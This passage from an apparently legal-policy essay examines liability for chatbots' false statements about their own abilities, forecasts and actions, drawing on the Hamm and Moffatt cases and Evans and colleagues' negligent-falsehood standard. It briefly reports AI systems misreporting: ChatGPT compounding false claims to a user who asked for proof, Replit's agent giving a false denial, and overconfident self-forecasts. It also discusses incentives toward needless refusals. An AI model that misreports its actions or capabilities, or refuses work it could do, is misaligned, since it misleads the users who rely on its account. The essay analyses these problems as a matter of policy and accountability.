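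If *t* is the threshold, delegating gains or loses (*p* − *t*)(*B* + *L*) compared with not delegating, so a wrong decision does more harm the further the true chance is from the threshold. Larger errors also mislead more people. Suppose many users each have a gain and a loss that add up to 500, but in different proportions, so that their thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If the model overstates its chance by *e*, and both the true and the stated chance are in that range, the average harm per user is 500*e*². Saying 90% when the truth is 85% does an average harm of 1.25. Saying 90% when the truth is 60% is an error six times as large, and it does 36 times as much harm, an average of 45.

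The threshold also varies between tasks. If the alternative offers no gain, a user who stands to gain 10 or lose 5 needs only a 33% chance of success, but one who stands to gain 100 or lose 10,000 needs 99%. Even if a model succeeds equally often at writing birthday limericks and calculating doses of medicine, saying it does so "reliably" can therefore be accurate enough for the limericks but dangerously wrong for the doses.

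This calculation is an illustration, not a legal test. In the United States, a statement can be material under *TSC* even if the truth would not have changed the decision. A user who needed 80% and got 85% would find it harder to prove reliance, because they would have delegated anyway.

Under German law, the statement only has to be capable of changing an average consumer's decision, even if no particular customer is shown to have decided differently. The Hamm judges relied on their own knowledge of how customers understand such claims. An overstatement of five points could be enough if many customers had thresholds within those five points.

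### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is more lenient than strict liability, but it does not depend on what anyone knew or intended. It also applies whether or not anyone was harmed, because tracing the consequences of each statement would be slow and expensive.

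Evaluators would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known by then, including facts that emerged after it was made. They would then judge whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time. They would consider AI systems of that time in general, because otherwise a company could excuse its false statements by deploying a weak model. In one of the paper's examples, a sales system claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only UVB, one part of it. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems, asked about the same hats, would have been much more truthful or admitted that they did not know.

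Comparing a model's statements with those of other systems works less well when the model describes itself. Other systems could read the specification of a hat, but they have no information about whether a particular AI product can send email. Models also share the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found, so a model that claims a 90% success rate and achieves 60% might look normal next to its rivals' forecasts about themselves. Evans and colleagues foresaw that systems with similar incentives could make the same false claims, and suggested that evaluators build their own system for comparison.

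A model's statements about itself can be checked more easily against the product's own records and the test results that a reasonable developer would have collected. Even a company without results for its own model could often learn more about it from other models' results than from the model's own account, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

Evans and colleagues also wanted serious falsehoods to count for more than small ones. They suggested giving each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and measuring how negligently false it is as

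(1 − accuracy)^*a*.

If *a* is 1, two half-true claims with a score of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. If *a* is 3, it takes eight such claims. But the formula does not account for how important a claim is. If a model had done neither thing, "I tried three versions of this limerick" and "I have reported this conversation" would both count as complete falsehoods, although only the second would change what most users do. A regulator that adopted the standard would still need a test of materiality.

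The paper also suggests that users can protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an independent auditor would consider the last answer misleading. If each question had an independent 50% chance of exposing a falsehood, three questions would leave one falsehood in eight undetected. But the chances are often not independent. When Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for proof, the same missing information led it to make more false claims. Evans and colleagues proposed testing for this directly by requiring that a system never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. Such a test would have been more useful to Brooks than an average error rate.

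### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) focus mainly on errors too small for anyone to sue over. They use "careless speech" to mean plausible, confident answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. Each answer may do little harm, but over time such answers could degrade a society's shared knowledge.

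They found only limited duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly for particular professions and public bodies. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but this does not help anyone judge whether its answers are true. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. A shop owner could not use it to recover a tax penalty caused by an AI bookkeeping assistant.

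Wachter and colleagues saw the most promise in a 2013 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google's search box had suggested the words "fraud" and "Scientology" after the name of a food-supplement company's chairman. The court held that these suggestions, though they reflected only what other people had searched for, were Google's own, and that users expected them to have some real connection with the name. But Google did not have to check its suggestions in advance and had to act only once somebody had told it about a violation.

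Aesthetify relied on the same Google judgment, which would have helped a company that fixed its chatbot as soon as it received a complaint. The Hamm court held that the Google case concerned a type of indirect liability that no longer applies in unfair competition law. If the Hamm judgment is upheld on appeal, companies in Germany will have a stricter duty for their chatbots' commercial statements than under the Google judgment.

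Wachter and colleagues proposed a new legal duty for providers of both general-purpose and specialised models to minimise careless speech. No company or public body would be the sole judge of truth. Providers would have to draw on a wide range of sources, report publicly on how they align their models with the facts, and involve local people when a topic is especially contentious.

Their diagnosis fits models' statements about themselves well. They argue that language models turn truth into a matter of frequency, and a model that says it can send email may be repeating what is generally true of AI assistants. Their remedy fits less well, because a wider range of sources might improve an answer about economics but would not show whether a particular product has an email function. An accurate list of the product's tools would show this without any public consultation.

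Later writers disagree about whether the problem needs new law. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) objects that providers' terms of service make users responsible, and concludes that providers must bear some of the responsibility. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) also discusses careless speech and its long-term effect on shared standards for testing claims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation by language models requires no new rights or legal categories, because it doesn't matter whether a mistake comes from a person's slip or from the careless design or operation of a machine.

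That last argument is largely convincing for false statements about what a product can do, since the court in *Hamm* and the tribunal in *Moffatt* were both able to decide their cases under existing rules. It is weaker where existing law has a gap. California recognises no claim for a negligent false promise, and few people will sue over a small loss, even if many others have suffered the same one.

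### Who decides what is accurate

A general duty of accuracy also needs an enforcer. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its model away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The draft, as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, assumes that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate outputs. A company might avoid the deception by being truthful about the model's aims.

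The State Attorneys General (2026) who commented on the draft agreed that consumers value accuracy, but said the FTC had misunderstood both the technology and the relationship between state and federal law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and two other organisations objected that the agency would violate the First Amendment by judging which outputs are accurate enough. Evans and colleagues (2021) similarly worried that political interests might capture whatever body judges truthfulness and use it for censorship or propaganda. They wanted such a body to concentrate on egregious untruths and let models express unpopular views with suitable caveats.

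A duty that covered only a model's statements about itself would avoid most of this dispute. Whether a mail server accepted a message, for example, is not a political question. The US Supreme Court has also held since 1980 that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, though courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer about its own product counts as commercial. Claims such as "I am politically neutral" would remain difficult, because people disagree about how to measure neutrality. A legislature could exclude them without weakening the duty for claims about email functions, forecasts or licences.

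### What to require of each kind of statement

A company should meet the strictest standard for statements about a model's functions and past actions, because it already has the information needed to make them accurate. The model should not say it can send email unless the product currently has a working email service, and the software should check this in the live product, not in a document written at launch. The model should not say "I have sent it" until the mail server has confirmed this. Otherwise the accurate answer is "I tried to send it, but I have no confirmation." If a developer or owner should have given a system information and did not, Evans and colleagues would plausibly assign responsibility as though the system had "knowingly" made the false statement. Fraud law is more lenient, since forgetting to pass on an error message is normally only careless.

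A system's promises about its own behaviour need a similar check. Evans and colleagues would probably treat a broken promise as negligent unless something unexpected made it much harder to keep. Breaking the promise "I will remind you on Friday" would not be negligent if a power cut stopped the reminder, but it would be if the product had no reminder function. This rule would fill the gap in California law.

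For forecasts, the company should compare the model's stated confidence with its results on the tasks customers bring, separately for groups such as short and long accounts. How much testing is enough depends partly on the success rate customers need. If most need at least 80%, the assistant should say "reliably" only where the tests make a lower rate unlikely. A result of 85 successes in 100 trials falls short, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%. With 340 successes in 400 trials, the measured rate is the same, but the plausible range narrows to about 81% to 88%. Giving users the measured rate is better still, because they need different success rates.

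The model should mark an explanation of its own reasoning as unverified unless somebody has tested it. Evans and colleagues say that nobody can yet properly check most of what a system says about its own internal states, and they find this acceptable as long as users understand which statements these are. Few loan applicants would know this without being told. People might soon start skipping a standard label, so the wording of the answer matters more. The model can say "An income this low is a ground for refusal under the lender's rules", which anyone can check. It should say "I refused because of your income" only after somebody has changed the income in a test like Karvonen and colleagues'.

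A model should never claim to hold a professional licence outside obvious fiction, and no error rate above zero is acceptable. It may say that a licensed clinician reviews its answers if that is true, but this is a statement about the product, and the company should check it as it would a statement about email.

### Models that deny what they can do

If a company must pay whenever its model falsely claims it can do a task, but not when it falsely claims it can't, the company has a reason to train the model to refuse, which would also hurt users. If a model succeeds 85% of the time but tells the user in the earlier example that its chance is 70%, the user does not delegate and misses an average gain of 25.

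A false denial, such as the one Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin, should count as a false statement. Evans and colleagues' standard already covers such denials. For forecasts, squared-error scores such as the Brier score penalise underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

This reply does not stop a model from saying "I don't know" to everything, which the standard proposed by Evans and colleagues allows. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes training models to match the force of an assertion to the evidence for it, by rewarding "I don't know" and penalising unjustified confidence. A developer who rewarded "I don't know" without checking whether the model knew the answer would produce an assistant that declines questions it could answer. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that avoid needless caveats, so competition should limit the problem. That is plausible for a chatbot that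 people can easily replace, but less so for one that a bank or an insurer has chosen for its customers.

### New tasks and new versions

A model that was well calibrated on last month's tasks may not stay that way, because customers bring new kinds of work and the company updates the model. A company under a strict duty could therefore be punished for a forecast that was accurate when it tested the model.

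The company can address this problem by limiting the claim and continuing to check it. "This version completed 85% of short accounts in our tests" stays true when customers bring longer ones, though the model should add that there are no results for those. Evans and colleagues suggest examining a system's first few hundred real conversations after launch, with the users' consent. They also suggest testing a minor update on conversations with the old model.

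A company can usually notice a drop in the assistant's success rate by checking a manageable number of accounts. If the rate on one kind of account falls from 85% to 75%, a company that checks 100 of them and investigates whenever 78 or fewer are correct has about a 79% chance of noticing. If the rate is still 85%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. This takes longer when mistakes come to light only months later, as when a tax office finds one in last year's accounts. Until the results are known, the assistant should describe the task as untested.

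### When a test creates evidence against the company

Lawyers might advise a company not to test its model's claims, because a bad result could later prove that the company knew they were false. This worry is justified in fraud cases.

A bad test result is a legal risk mainly when the company ignores it. If tests show a 60% success rate and the assistant tells customers so, the results support the company's defence. A company that avoids testing is also at risk, since it may be negligent, and on the Hamm court's main ground its ignorance would make no difference. A court can also judge the company by what a reasonable developer would have found out, just as Evans and colleagues would judge a weak model by what contemporary AI can recognise.

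Extensive testing will uncover more weaknesses than a company can correct at once, and a claimant's lawyer could use the company's list of them. The judge in *Walters* offered some protection by refusing to treat it as negligence that a company knows in general that its model makes mistakes. Legislators could go further and treat it as evidence of care when a company promptly tests and corrects its model. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* predicts that providers who sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act will similarly hope to face less liability if they diligently apply its measures. Such protection should depend on what the company did with its test results.
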